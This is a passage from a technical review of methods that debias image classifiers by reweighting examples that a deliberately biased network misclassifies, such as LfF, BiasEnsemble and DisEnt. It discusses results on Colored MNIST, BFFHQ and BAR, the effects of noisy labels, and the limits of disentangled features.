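| Colored MNIST | 50.34% | 49.90% | 74.01% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, set 1 | 22.72% | 25.15% | 41.37% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, set 2 | 20.71% | 22.90% | 41.29% |

Without GCE, LfF was no better than standard training on the digits and only about two points better on the photographs. Reweighting achieves little if f_B is an ordinary network. One likely reason is that f_B and f_D then learn in much the same way, so their losses on each image are similar and the score W differs little between the two kinds of example.

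The learning curves support this explanation. An ordinary network and the f_B trained with GCE both reached 100% accuracy on aligned images. On conflicting images, the ordinary network reached about 50%, while f_B stayed close to the 10% expected from random guessing. Nam and colleagues concluded that f_B used only the bias attribute. However, a network that used only colour would score 0% on conflicting images, so f_B may have learned a little about shape.

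In a reply to a NeurIPS reviewer, the authors also discussed two alternatives to GCE, focal loss and early stopping. Focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by a power of (1 − p), which reduces the influence of easy examples, and they pointed out that training f_B requires increasing that influence. They considered early stopping unnecessary because their learning curves showed f_B still relying on the easy examples late in training. They were clearly right about focal loss, but later measurements on other datasets cast doubt on their conclusion about early stopping.

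### How biased f_B really is

Lee, Park and colleagues compared the usual f_B, trained with GCE, to one trained on explicit bias labels. They used Colored MNIST and BFFHQ with 1% conflicting images. The f_B trained with GCE had higher unbiased accuracy, which means it had learned more of the target. It also produced a smaller difference in weight between aligned and conflicting examples, which made f_D less accurate.

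On Colored MNIST, f_B ended LfF training with an unbiased accuracy of 15.02%, close to the 10% that a network using only colour would get. It was much less biased on photographs. It correctly classified 55.84% of the conflicting test images in BFFHQ, 69.07% in BAR and 36.3% in Dogs & Cats, a set of pet photographs with colour as the bias attribute. A network that used only the bias attribute would get none of these images right. The BAR network started from pretrained weights, which may have helped it to recognise the actions.

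Lee, Park and colleagues blame the conflicting images in f_B's training set. To test this, they removed some of those images from f_B's data but still trained f_D on the full set. For this test they trained f_B with cross-entropy, so GCE could not account for any improvement. The table gives f_D's accuracy on the unbiased test set for Colored MNIST and on conflicting images for the other two datasets.

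| Conflicting images kept for f_B | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 58.48% | 62.10% | 53.10% |
| 80% | 66.47% | 69.88% | 61.18% |
| 60% | 73.87% | 73.96% | 71.00% |
| 40% | 77.87% | 77.60% | 75.38% |
| 20% | 81.58% | 79.36% | 79.22% |

On Colored MNIST, removing about 390 of some 55,000 images raised accuracy by 23 points. This accuracy was also higher than the 76.81% that LfF reached in the same study with GCE and all the images. f_B does not need a special loss such as GCE if its training data are clean enough.

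Removing aligned images as well reversed most of the gain. With 20% of each kind left, accuracy on Colored MNIST was 63.21%. The proportion of conflicting images was then the same as in the full dataset, which suggests that the proportion matters more than the number. A filter for f_B's data must therefore remove conflicting images without discarding many aligned ones.

### BiasEnsemble

The removal experiment used knowledge of which images were conflicting. BiasEnsemble, the method that Lee, Park and colleagues propose, estimates this without bias labels:

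1. Train a new network with GCE for 1,000 iterations, while it is still learning mainly the bias.
2. Mark every training image whose correct label has a probability below 0.99 as suspected of conflicting.
3. Repeat this with four more networks that start from different random weights.
4. Remove an image from f_B's training set if at least three of the five networks marked it.
5. Train f_B on the remaining images with cross-entropy, and train f_D on the full dataset as before.

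The removed images still pass through f_B when the method calculates weights for f_D. Since f_B has not trained on them, it should have a high loss on those that actually conflict with the bias. DisEnt uses the filtered data to train the bias encoder and its classifier, which together act as f_B.

The networks vote because a bias such as gender consists of several visible cues, and each network may learn only some of them. Lee, Park and colleagues used heat maps to find the parts of a face that mattered most to each network's prediction. The important region covered 98% of the lips and 5% of the eyebrows for one network, but 18% of the lips and 74% of the eyebrows for another.

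On Colored MNIST, filtering with a single network kept 4.6% of the conflicting images and 84% of the aligned ones on average, though the share of aligned images varied widely between runs. Filtering by a vote of five networks kept 1.4% of the conflicting images and 99.96% of the aligned ones. The vote worked less well on real photographs, where it kept 24% of the conflicting images in BFFHQ and 51% in BAR.

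A stricter vote removed nearly all the conflicting faces in BFFHQ, but it also removed 43% of the aligned ones, and LfF's accuracy fell from 75.08% to 70.00%. The paper describes this rule as removing an image only if all five networks mark it. That would remove fewer images than the majority vote, so the numbers instead fit a rule that removes an image if any of the five networks marks it.

The next table gives the gain from BiasEnsemble in percentage points, first for LfF and then for DisEnt.

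| Dataset | 0.5% conflicting | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 6.2 / 2.9 | 4.4 / 2.1 | 1.0 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.2 |
| BFFHQ | 2.2 / 5.5 | 5.8 / 7.5 | 7.2 / 9.6 | 5.7 / 4.2 |
| Dogs & Cats | – | 9.8 / 15.0 | – | 4.3 / 5.3 |
| BAR | – | 3.2 / 3.0 | – | 0.9 / 1.8 |

Both methods improved in every case, though some gains are within the variation between runs. On BFFHQ with 0.5% conflicting images, LfF gained 2.2 points, while its standard deviation over five runs was about 3 points with or without BiasEnsemble. The accuracies also come from each run's best result on the test set, so they are probably higher than a user could expect in practice. The gains on Dogs & Cats are still large enough to be convincing.

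The five short runs add 5,000 iterations to the usual 50,000. This extra training does not explain the improvement, since LfF stayed at 76.96% on Colored MNIST when trained for 55,000 iterations, while BiasEnsemble reached 81.17%. Averaging the predictions of five f_B networks inside LfF, without removing any images, lowered accuracy on the same data to 66.73%. Each of the five networks gradually learned the target from the conflicting images, which is evidence against the claim that GCE makes early stopping unnecessary.

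GCE still helps in the short runs, where replacing it with cross-entropy reduced LfF's accuracy from 81.52% to 71.84% on Dogs & Cats and from 75.08% to 70.90% on BFFHQ.

Even after filtering, f_B correctly classified 38% of the conflicting test faces in BFFHQ and 54% of the conflicting images in BAR. Lee, Park and colleagues acknowledge that some conflicting images stay in the data. But even a perfect filter might not make f_B perfectly biased, because the aligned images also show the target. For example, f_B can learn what young faces look like from an image of a young woman labeled "young", even if gender is the easier cue.

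### A committee of biased classifiers

Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee*, also found a single biased network unreliable. On CelebA, the share of its errors that were conflicting images changed considerably with the learning rate, and by up to four percentage points with the random start. They replaced f_B with a committee that stays active throughout training and sets the weights itself.

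For CelebA the committee has 40 small classifiers, each trained on a random sample of only 300 images. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training set, so such a sample contains two or three of them on average, too few to teach most of the classifiers to recognise the group. If c is the share of the committee that classifies an image correctly, the image's weight in training the main classifier is

w = 1/(c + 0.02).

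An image that every member classifies correctly has a weight of 0.98, and one that every member gets wrong has a weight of 50. The members also learn to match the main classifier's outputs on images outside their own samples. As the main classifier improves, the committee becomes less biased, and the images that are still difficult get the largest weights.

This last step seems to contradict BiasEnsemble, which is designed to keep f_B as biased as possible, but it helped in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 64.1% with a single biased classifier, 81.3% with the committee and 85.5% when the committee also learned from the main classifier. An auxiliary network that loses its bias may help one method and harm the other because the two papers use different weight formulas.

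All these classifiers use features from a network trained on the images without class labels, which makes them harder to compare with LfF. On BAR, Kim and colleagues report a conflicting accuracy of 48.15% for LfF, 52.31% for DisEnt and 62.03% for the committee. But ordinary training on the same features gave 60.88%, so the committee added only 1.15 points. It added much more on CelebA, where ordinary training on these features had a worst-group accuracy of only 38.5%.

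In practice, using the committee also requires some knowledge of the bias. Kim and colleagues chose its settings for CelebA and BAR by measuring accuracy on validation images that conflict with the bias, and someone has to identify those images first.

*Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council* (2024) applies a similar idea to medical images. With 99% aligned training data, its method averaged 78.15% across aligned and conflicting accuracy, compared with 70.94% for LfF and 72.40% for DisEnt. Its advantage almost disappeared with 95% aligned data, which contains more conflicting examples. The averages were then about 79%, 78% and 77%, respectively.

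### Synthetic aligned images

*Diffusing DeBias* trains f_B only on generated images. It first trains a diffusion model, which generates images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The model receives a class label and learns what images of that class look like. If 95% or more of the training images in a class share a background or a gender, most of the images generated for that class should share it too.

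The method generates 1,000 images per class and trains a classifier on them with ordinary cross-entropy. This classifier never trains on the real conflicting images, so it cannot memorise them. In one version, it replaces f_B in LfF. Its weights stay fixed, and its loss on each real image determines how much that image counts in training f_D. In another version, the real images on which it makes the worst errors form the conflicting groups for Group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group.

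| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | BFFHQ, conflicting | BAR, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| LfF | 78.00% | 62.97% | 62.98% |
| LfF with the synthetic-data classifier | 91.56% | 70.93% | 72.81% |
| Group DRO with estimated groups | 90.81% | 74.67% | 70.40% |

On Waterbirds, the new version of LfF matched Group DRO with true bias labels, which scored 91.40%. These gains are large, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the synthetic images. The LfF score on BAR comes from the original LfF paper, which used a ResNet-18 for that dataset. The new biased classifier is a deeper network, a DenseNet-121 pretrained on ImageNet.

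*Diffusing DeBias* also reports that the classifier's errors distinguished aligned from conflicting training images with 89% accuracy on Waterbirds and 96% on BFFHQ. If these are ordinary accuracies, they are poor evidence of success, because labeling every image aligned would score 95% and 99.5%. The improvement in f_D is better evidence that the weights were useful.

On ordinary CIFAR-10, with no added bias, the Group DRO version reached 84.16%, compared with 83.26% for standard training. The method's main drawback is computing time. The diffusion model for BFFHQ took about 14 hours to train on one graphics processor, even with the images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The generated images may also be worse when the training set is very small.

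Another difficulty is that a diffusion model does not always reproduce or strengthen the bias of its training data. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) varied the settings of the sampler, the procedure that removes the noise, without changing the trained model. In experiments that included BFFHQ, some settings amplified the bias and others reduced it. For *Diffusing DeBias*, two people checked whether the generated images contained the bias, but a user who does not know what the bias is could not do this.

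## Scoring and reweighting the examples the biased network gets wrong

LfF uses the errors of f_B to decide how much each training image should count for f_D. To do this, it compares the two networks' losses on the same image. Let ℓ_B and ℓ_D be the losses of f_B and f_D on an image, both measured with cross-entropy even though f_B trains with GCE. The relative difficulty score of the image is

W = ℓ_B / (ℓ_B + ℓ_D).

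W lies between 0 and 1. It is 0.5 when both networks have the same loss on the image, close to 1 when only f_B has a high loss, and close to 0 when only f_D does.

### The training loop

Nam and colleagues train the two networks side by side:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images from the training set (256 in their experiments).
2. Update f_B to reduce its GCE loss on the batch, with every image counting equally.
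3. Compute the cross-entropy loss of both networks on each image, and add it to a moving average kept for that image.
4. Compute W for each image from the two averages.
5. Update f_D to reduce its cross-entropy loss, with each image's loss multiplied by W.

They repeat this for 100 passes through the training set on Colored MNIST and 200 on Corrupted CIFAR-10.

The moving average keeps the weights stable. Its decay is 0.7, which in the usual notation means that if ℓ_t is the loss on an image at its t-th visit, the average is

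m_t = 0.7 m_(t−1) + 0.3 ℓ_t.

If the loss on a green 0 drops from 4.6 to 0.1 and stays there, its running average is still 3.25 after one visit and 1.64 after three. Each image comes up once per pass, so a single unusual update cannot change that image's weight much.

### The weights on coloured digits

Suppose 1% of the coloured digits conflict, and f_B gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on aligned images and 0.01 on conflicting ones. Early in training, f_D gives it 0.5 on both. The weights are then

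aligned: 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.693) ≈ 0.014
conflicting: 4.61 / (4.61 + 0.693) ≈ 0.87.

A conflicting image counts about 61 times as much as an aligned one. The conflicting images together carry about 38% of the total weight, up from 1%. In an unbiased dataset with ten digits and ten colours, they would carry 90%.

Colour is still useful to f_D under these weights, but much less so. Among the red images, the 0s have 62% of the weight, and a classifier that uses only colour can reach a loss of 1.50 at best, compared with 2.30 for guessing. Colour alone therefore removes 35% of the loss, down from 97% in standard training. f_D can reduce most of the remaining loss only by learning shape.

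The weights change as f_D improves. In the next table, f_B stays fixed and f_D gives the correct label the same probability on both kinds of image.

| Probability under f_D | W, aligned | W, conflicting | Conflicting share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.67 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 0.014 | 0.87 | 38% |
| 0.9 | 0.087 | 0.98 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2% |

The conflicting share falls because the aligned images regain weight once f_D classifies them as confidently as f_B does. This does little harm if f_D has learned shape, but the correction also disappears if f_D has learned colour. The two networks then have the same losses, W is 0.5 for every image, and the conflicting share returns to 1%. Because f_D's loss is in the denominator, a conflicting image loses weight when f_D fails on it. The score therefore has to steer f_D away from colour early in training.

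In *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tracked the weights during training. At first neither network has learned much, so all weights are near 0.5. On Colored MNIST, the average weight of conflicting images relative to aligned ones then rose and later fell, and f_D's accuracy on conflicting test images rose and fell with it. Do and colleagues attribute the decline to f_B, whose loss eventually dropped faster on the conflicting images than on the aligned ones. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the relative weight of conflicting images kept rising.

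The score is also very sensitive to how confident f_B is on aligned images. With f_D at 0.5, raising f_B's probability on them from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the conflicting share from 38% to 86%, and at 0.9999 the share is 98%. f_B's confidence on conflicting images has little effect. Lowering its probability on them from 0.01 to 0.0011 raises the share by only one percentage point. The formula has no term that sets the share to the 90% of an unbiased dataset, so it can end up well below or above that.

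The scores occasionally fail altogether. Do and colleagues found that when f_B was LeNet5, a small convolutional network without batch normalisation (a standard step that rescales the signals inside a network), its cross-entropy loss could jump to the hundreds on both kinds of image and never recover. Aligned images then had weights close to 1, and f_D became less accurate. They attribute the jump to GCE, which lets the rare conflicting images have little effect on f_B until one of them produces a very large update. They suspect this instability is one reason why published LfF scores on Colored MNIST with 0.5% conflicting images range from about 52% to 91%. That remains a guess, because the high scores came from convolutional networks with batch normalisation and the low ones from simpler fully connected networks, which may also be worse at recognising shapes.

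### What the weights should be

Nam and colleagues offer no derivation of W. Do and colleagues derive a weight from the aim of removing the correlation. The average training loss is an average over the values of the bias attribute a_b and, for each of them, over the labels y that occur with it:

Σ_b p(a_b) Σ_y p(y | a_b) × loss(y, a_b).

The correlation enters through p(y | a_b). Multiplying each example's loss by 1/p(y | a_b) cancels it, so every label counts equally for every colour. Statisticians use the same correction, inverse probability weighting, to estimate the effect of a treatment when some other factor influenced who received it.

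For the coloured digits, 99% of red images are 0s, so a red 0 gets a weight of 1/0.99 ≈ 1.01. Only 0.11% of green images are 0s, so a green 0 gets a weight of 900. The conflicting images then contribute 0.01 × 900 = 9 to the average weight, and the aligned ones contribute 0.99 × 1.01 ≈ 1. The conflicting images therefore have 90% of the total weight, which matches their share of an unbiased dataset.

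Without bias labels, p(y | a_b) is unknown. Do and colleagues replace it with the probability p_B that a network trained with GCE gives to the label, on the grounds that a network using only colour would output exactly p(y | a_b). They train this network first and then fix the weights at

w = min(1/p_B, γ),

where the cap γ prevents enormous weights. With the f_B of the example, the weights would be 1.01 and 100, so the conflicting images would get half of the total. That is more than the 38% under W, but still short of 90%.

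When 0.5% of the images are conflicting, Do and colleagues reason that each should count about 99.5/0.5 ≈ 200 times as much as an aligned image, which suggests a cap of 200. They call this full debiasing. It gives the conflicting images half of the total weight, which would balance a dataset with two classes, but with ten classes the exact factor is about 1,800. On Colored MNIST, which has ten classes, a cap of 200 still gave the best accuracy on conflicting images of all the caps they tried, from 50 to a million. Exact balance may not be the best target when there are only a few hundred conflicting images, since a network can memorise images that dominate its training.

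Another result points the same way. Do and colleagues also computed the weights from true bias labels. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 the exact weights did worse than both the estimated weights and LfF when conflicting images were very rare:

| Conflicting images | Exact weights | Estimated weights | LfF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 36.50% | 45.76% | 41.95% |
| 1% | 46.41% | 51.64% | 53.36% |
| 5% | 70.29% | 70.45% | 70.04% |

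The comparison may not be entirely fair, because on this dataset they introduced the estimated weights gradually during training. They found that fixed weights slow learning because almost all images have tiny weights from the start. W starts near 0.5 for every image, so it avoids this problem without an extra step.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Disagreement Probability*, arrive at a more extreme ideal. They divide the training set into an aligned and a conflicting group and minimise the larger of the two average losses. As long as the conflicting group has the larger loss, the aligned images drop out of this objective and the conflicting ones should get all the weight. To make sure the conflicting group has the larger loss at the start, they initialise f_D as a copy of f_B.

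They do not know the groups, so they draw each image with a probability proportional to 1 − p_B. In the example, this value is 0.01 for an aligned image and 0.99 for a conflicting one, so half of the images drawn would be conflicting. The probabilities stay fixed, even if f_D later does better on the conflicting group and the condition no longer holds. Han and colleagues note that the best scale for such weights is still an open question, and the methods described here use different scales.

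### A score with no setting of its own

Nam and colleagues gave W no tuning parameter so that using it would require as little human knowledge as possible. Dividing by the sum of the losses keeps every weight between 0 and 1 and scales it according to the current state of f_D. JTT instead multiplies the weight of every misclassified example by a constant that the user must choose. LfF as a whole has two settings, the q of GCE and the decay of the moving average, but Nam and colleagues fixed both at 0.7.

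This convenience is useful in practice. The weights of Do and colleagues did better than LfF in five of six comparisons on Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, by at most four points. But the best cap ranged from 20 to 5,000 across their datasets, and the best training time for the biased network ranged from 1 to 160 passes. A user who does not know how common the conflicting examples are would struggle to choose either value.

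Other methods use a biased network without weighting examples. RUBi, a method for answering questions about images, computes a mask from the biased network's prediction and applies it to the main network's prediction during training. If the mask already favours the correct answer, the loss is small and the example has little influence. Nam and colleagues replaced W in LfF with this rule and measured unbiased accuracy on Colored MNIST.

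| Aligned training images | Standard training | LfF with RUBi's rule | LfF with W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.63% | 78.22% | 85.39% |
| 98% | 62.29% | 64.92% | 80.48% |
| 99% | 50.34% | 52.41% | 74.01% |
| 99.5% | 35.34% | 36.42% | 63.39% |

RUBi's rule improved on standard training by less than three points at every level. Nam and colleagues conclude that reweighting generally works better than changing predictions. One rule tested on one dataset is weak evidence for that, and later results contradict it. BiasBal, which also changes predictions, adds log p(y | a_b) to the network's score for each class during training and leaves it out at test time. The network's own scores then do not have to account for the correlation. With true bias labels, BiasBal was more accurate than the exact weights in all nine settings that Do and colleagues tested. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 0.5% conflicting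 images, for example, its accuracy was 45.52%, compared with 36.50% for the exact weights.

When they estimated p(y | a_b) with a biased network instead, changing the predictions was slightly better than reweighting on Colored MNIST (96.91% against 95.57%) but clearly worse on Corrupted CIFAR-10 (38.35% against 45.76%). The RUBi experiment is good evidence for W over that particular rule, but it does not establish whether reweighting is better than changing the predictions in general.

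### Four reasons for a large loss

So far, every image f_B got wrong was bias-conflicting. In real data, f_B can get an image wrong for at least four reasons, which need different treatment.

| Kind of example | Illustration | Why f_B fails | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-conflicting | A green 0 | The colour points to another digit | More weight |
| Mislabelled | A red 0 with the label 1 | The label is wrong | Correction, or little weight |
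| Intrinsically hard | A 4 that looks like a 9, in a very faint shade of the usual colour for 4s | The image is unclear | Depends on whether there is anything to learn from it |
| From a rare class | One of only a few 7s in the dataset | The network has seen too few of them | Often more weight, but to balance the classes |

Comparing two losses only partly helps with the hard images. If both networks give the correct label a probability of 0.01, W is 0.5, which is below the 0.87 of a conflicting image in the example but still 35 times the weight of an ordinary aligned image. Images from rare classes can have the same problem. A network learns these classes slowly, so its loss may be larger on a correctly labelled rare-class image than on a mislabelled common-class image.

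Mislabelled images are the most damaging of these because they train f_D to give wrong answers. Suppose 10% of the labels in the example are wrong and both networks give those labels a probability of 0.01. Each mislabelled image has a W of only 0.5, but there are so many that together they carry about 70% of the total weight, while the conflicting images carry 11%. If f_D then memorises a wrong label and f_B does not, that image's W rises towards 1.

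### Training with wrong labels

Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, tested this by replacing some labels with random ones. After training, the weights that LfF and DisEnt gave to correctly labelled conflicting images overlapped with those of mislabelled aligned images, so the score could not be used to separate the two groups. The table gives unbiased accuracy, and its last column is DENEB, their proposed method.

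| Dataset | Conflicting | Random labels | Standard training | LfF | DisEnt | DENEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 10% | 39.24% | 29.87% | 31.49% | 91.81% |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 50% | 70.13% | 57.97% | 69.20% | 94.55% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 10% | 25.43% | 24.51% | 22.52% | 26.05% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 50% | 31.86% | 29.68% | 28.35% | 35.32% |
| BAR | – | 10% | 54.37% | 53.62% | 55.80% | 62.30% |
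| BFFHQ, gender as target | – | 10% | 71.38% | 54.35% | 67.44% | 75.24% |

LfF scored below standard training in every row, and DisEnt did in all but one. Some of the differences are small, but LfF scored 9 points lower on Colored MNIST with 10% random labels and 17 points lower on BFFHQ. Both methods are therefore risky on data with unchecked labels.

Ahn and Yun argue that any score based on the given label will fail in this way. Their results are mixed, since JTT also uses the labels and reached 63.24% in the first row, well above standard training. But on Corrupted CIFAR-10, JTT too was worse than standard training.

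Ahn and Yun tried removing the wrong labels first, using several existing methods for noisy data. These methods identified almost all of roughly 5,000 mislabelled images, but they also discarded valuable conflicting images because they treat a large loss as a sign of error. When the researchers multiplied the loss on the conflicting images by 50, the same methods kept many more of them and still removed the wrong labels. This required knowing which images conflicted, but it showed that debiasing should come first.

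DENEB follows that order and scores images without using their labels:

1. Train a biased network for a few passes on all images, then continue only with those whose loss is small. These are mostly aligned images with correct labels.
2. Compute the entropy of the network's prediction on every training image, which measures how undecided the network is between the classes.
3. Train the final network on images drawn with a probability proportional to this entropy, using a loss that tolerates wrong labels. The reported results use GCE.

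A red 0 mislabelled as a 1 gets a low score, because the score doesn't depend on the label and the biased network is sure that the image is a 0. A green 0 should get a high score, because its colour suggests a 1 but its shape suggests a 0.

This only works if the biased network has learned something about shape. A network that used colour alone would give a green 0 and a green 1 the same entropy. LfF needs f_B to use the target attribute as little as possible, but the entropy score needs a network whose output reflects disagreement between the two attributes. This may partly explain why DENEB's advantage was very large on Colored MNIST but less than a point on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% conflicting images.

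### Finding conflicting examples by self-influence

Jung, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, asked whether a standard tool for finding wrong labels could find conflicting images. Self-influence estimates how much the loss on a training example would change if the network had trained without that example. If g is the gradient of the loss on the example and H the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, the estimate is

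gᵀ H⁻¹ g.

To save computing time, they calculate it for the network's last layer only.

A dog labeled "cat" has a high self-influence, because no other image would lead the network to call it a cat. Self-influence worked poorly for finding conflicting images on Colored MNIST, Corrupted CIFAR-10, BFFHQ and Waterbirds, though they might be expected to score high for the same reason. Jung and colleagues selected as many of the highest-scoring images as there were conflicting ones, and in most cases fewer than 25% of the selected images conflicted. That is better than chance when 1% of the images conflict, but most of the extra weight would go to images that don't.

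DisEnt's explanation is that a conflicting image has a correct label and shares the target attribute with the aligned images. A seagull photographed in a desert still looks like a seagull, so a network that has learned about seagulls from the usual pictures over the sea can partly recognise it without having trained on it. What the network learns from correctly labelled images doesn't similarly help it predict the wrong label on a mislabelled image.

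The remedy is to measure self-influence before the network has learned much about the target. Jung and colleagues train with GCE for only five passes, and the selection becomes more precise on all the datasets. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, precision fell as training continued, which again suggests that f_B is a better detector early in training than at the end. In BFFHQ, the clearest exceptions, such as boys and very elderly women, had the highest scores. Old women who looked younger had lower scores.

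They then select the 100 highest-scoring images in each class, do this with three networks from different random starts, and keep the images that all three select. They train an existing classifier a little further on these images, together with batches from the rest of the training set. For classifiers already trained with LfF, this raised accuracy by 1 to 7 points in all nine settings with severe bias, so LfF's weights had evidently not removed all of the bias. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 5% conflicting images, for example, accuracy went from 46.15% to 51.95%.

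None of these experiments added wrong labels to the biased data. Self-influence also detects wrong labels, so it would probably select mislabelled images along with the conflicting ones, and the extra training would reinforce the errors.

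## Separating target features from bias features in DisEnt

DisEnt makes new conflicting examples by combining the shape of one image with the colour of another, so it must store shape and colour separately. This is hard to learn from data in which each shape almost always comes with the same colour.

### Two encoders and two classifiers

DisEnt passes each image x through two encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. E_i should produce the target features, z_i = E_i(x), and E_b the bias features, z_b = E_b(x). On Colored MNIST, both encoders are small fully connected networks, and each list has 16 numbers. On BFFHQ, they are ResNet-18s, and each list has 512 numbers.

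The method joins the two lists into one vector, z = [z_i; z_b], and gives it to two linear classifiers, C_i and C_b. Both predict the label y. E_i and C_i together correspond to f_D in LfF, and E_b and C_b correspond to f_B. Lee, Kim and colleagues train all four parts with the loss

L_dis = W(z) CE(C_i(z), y) + λ_dis GCE(C_b(z), y).

The constant λ_dis sets the strength of the second term. DisEnt uses GCE and W for the same purposes as LfF, but computes W from the losses of C_b and C_i.

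No term in L_dis compares z_i with z_b or uses a colour label, so any separation of target features from bias features must come from which loss trains each encoder.

### What the gradient rule prevents

Since C_i is linear, its class scores are

s = A z_i + B z_b + c,

where A and B are matrices of weights and c is a list of constants. Let p be the predicted probabilities and e_y a vector with a 1 for the correct label and 0 elsewhere. Apart from the factor W, the gradients of the cross-entropy loss are

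with respect to z_i: Aᵀ(p − e_y)
with respect to z_b: Bᵀ(p − e_y)
with respect to B: (p − e_y) z_bᵀ.

DisEnt uses the gradient of C_i's loss for z_i to update E_i and discards the gradient for z_b, so this loss never changes E_b. Likewise, it uses C_b's loss to update E_b but not E_i.

Without this rule, C_i's loss on the heavily weighted green 0s would train E_b to detect shape, and E_b would lose its bias. C_b's loss would also train E_i to detect colour.

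However, E_i can still learn colour from C_i's own loss, because colour predicts the label for most images and the weights only partly offset this. In the worked example for W, using colour alone still reduced the loss by 35% at a typical early stage of training. E_b can also learn shape from C_b's loss, because a red 0 has the shape of a 0 as well as the colour red.

The rule also doesn't block the gradient for B, so C_i can learn to use whatever z_b contains. Similarly, C_b can learn to use the digit's shape from z_i. This would lower C_b's loss on green 0s, which would lower their weight W.

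### Why the prediction should ignore the bias features

At test time, DisEnt predicts with C_i on the joined vector, which includes z_b. To be accurate on unbiased data, C_i's predictions must not depend on the colour in z_b, but L_dis does not force B towards zero, and z_b predicts the label almost perfectly in the training data.

Letting C_i use z_b during training even has some benefit. If C_i can already get colour from z_b, having E_i encode it in z_i as well adds little, so z_i may end up with less colour. But this works only to the extent that C_i relies on z_b, and that reliance would make its later predictions worse.

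Feature swapping should break C_i's reliance on z_b. After 10,000 steps, C_i also has to predict the label of z_i when z_b comes from a different image and so doesn't reliably predict that label. But swapping does not remove colour from z_i. If the z_i of a red 0 contains red, then red still predicts 0 in the swapped pair, and C_i may rely on it more because z_b has become unreliable.

A simpler design would give C_i only z_i. *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues, 2023) uses this design in Signal is Harder (SiH), a later method with the same pair of encoders. Lee, Kim and colleagues do not report how DisEnt performs without z_b in the prediction.

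### Two meanings of "disentangled"

Lee, Kim and colleagues call their features disentangled when one vector holds the target attributes and the other holds the bias attributes. They give no formal definition and also describe features as disentangled "to a certain degree".

Research on representation learning usually sets a stricter standard. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) write that the field has no single accepted definition of disentanglement, but researchers share the intuition that changing one property of the image should change one part of the representation. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) make this exact by requiring the matrix of derivatives of every number in the representation with respect to every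 true property to be diagonal once the numbers are in the right order.

DisEnt needs something weaker. Its matrix has four blocks:

| | Shape changes | Colour changes |
|---|---|---|
| Target features | ∂z_i/∂shape | ∂z_i/∂colour |
| Bias features | ∂z_b/∂shape | ∂z_b/∂colour |

For swapping to work cleanly, z_i should not change with colour and z_b should not change with shape, so ∂z_i/∂colour and ∂z_b/∂shape should both be zero. The components of z_i can still mix a digit's thickness and slant in any way. L_dis rewards features that carry shape in z_i and colour in z_b, but it does not penalise nonzero values of those two derivatives.

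Locatello and colleagues prove that images alone cannot determine the right separation. Suppose a digit's thickness t and slant s are independent standard normal variables. The mixtures (t + s)/√2 and (t − s)/√2 are then also independent and standard normal. A model built on the mixtures can generate exactly the same images as one built on t and s, so no method can identify the correct pair from the images alone. The theorem also covers more than two independent properties and distributions other than the normal.

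Träuble and colleagues show that correlation between attributes makes them harder to separate for models that learn by generating images from independent variables. A model that kept digit and colour in separate, independent variables would generate every combination equally often, so 90% of its coloured digits would be conflicting. Only 1% are conflicting in the biased training set, so the model must mix the two attributes in its variables to fit the data best.

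Experiments on 4,260 models correlated pairs of properties and measured how hard each pair was to separate in the representation. For the size and viewing angle of simple 3D objects, the score rose from 0.08 without correlation to 0.38 with strong correlation, while the median for other pairs stayed at about 0.09. The effect was smaller on two other datasets. Some supervision made the properties much easier to separate. A correction using 100 images labelled with both properties reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17, and training on pairs of images that differed in one property often separated the properties perfectly.

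Neither theorem rules out DisEnt, which has class labels, does not have to generate images and assumes that the network learns the bias first. But the label agrees with both attributes in 99% of the training images, so DisEnt can distinguish the attributes only by using the few conflicting images and the order of learning. How well it separates them therefore depends on how well the assumption behind f_B holds.

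Locatello and colleagues also found that, across more than 12,000 models, the random seed and hyperparameters seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Identifying the well-separated models required labels for the true properties. DisEnt's users have the same problem because they cannot check whether z_i is free of the bias without bias labels.

### Projections and reconstructed images

Lee, Kim and colleagues used the bias labels for their benchmarks to examine the features. They first projected the vectors from Colored MNIST onto a plane with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar vectors close together. The target features z_i clustered by digit and the bias features by colour. Digit is therefore the main source of variation in z_i, but a weaker trace of colour could remain without changing the clusters.

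DisEnt also trained a decoder to rebuild images from the joined vector, without letting the decoder's loss change the encoders. Joining one digit's z_i with another's z_b produced an image with the first digit's shape and the second's colour. On BFFHQ, gender followed z_b and age followed z_i, though the age changes were clearer in some images than in others.

These pictures are the most intuitive evidence in the paper, but they have a similar weakness. If both vectors contained colour, the decoder could use only the copy in z_b, and the features would look just as well separated in the pictures.

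### Accuracy before and after swapping

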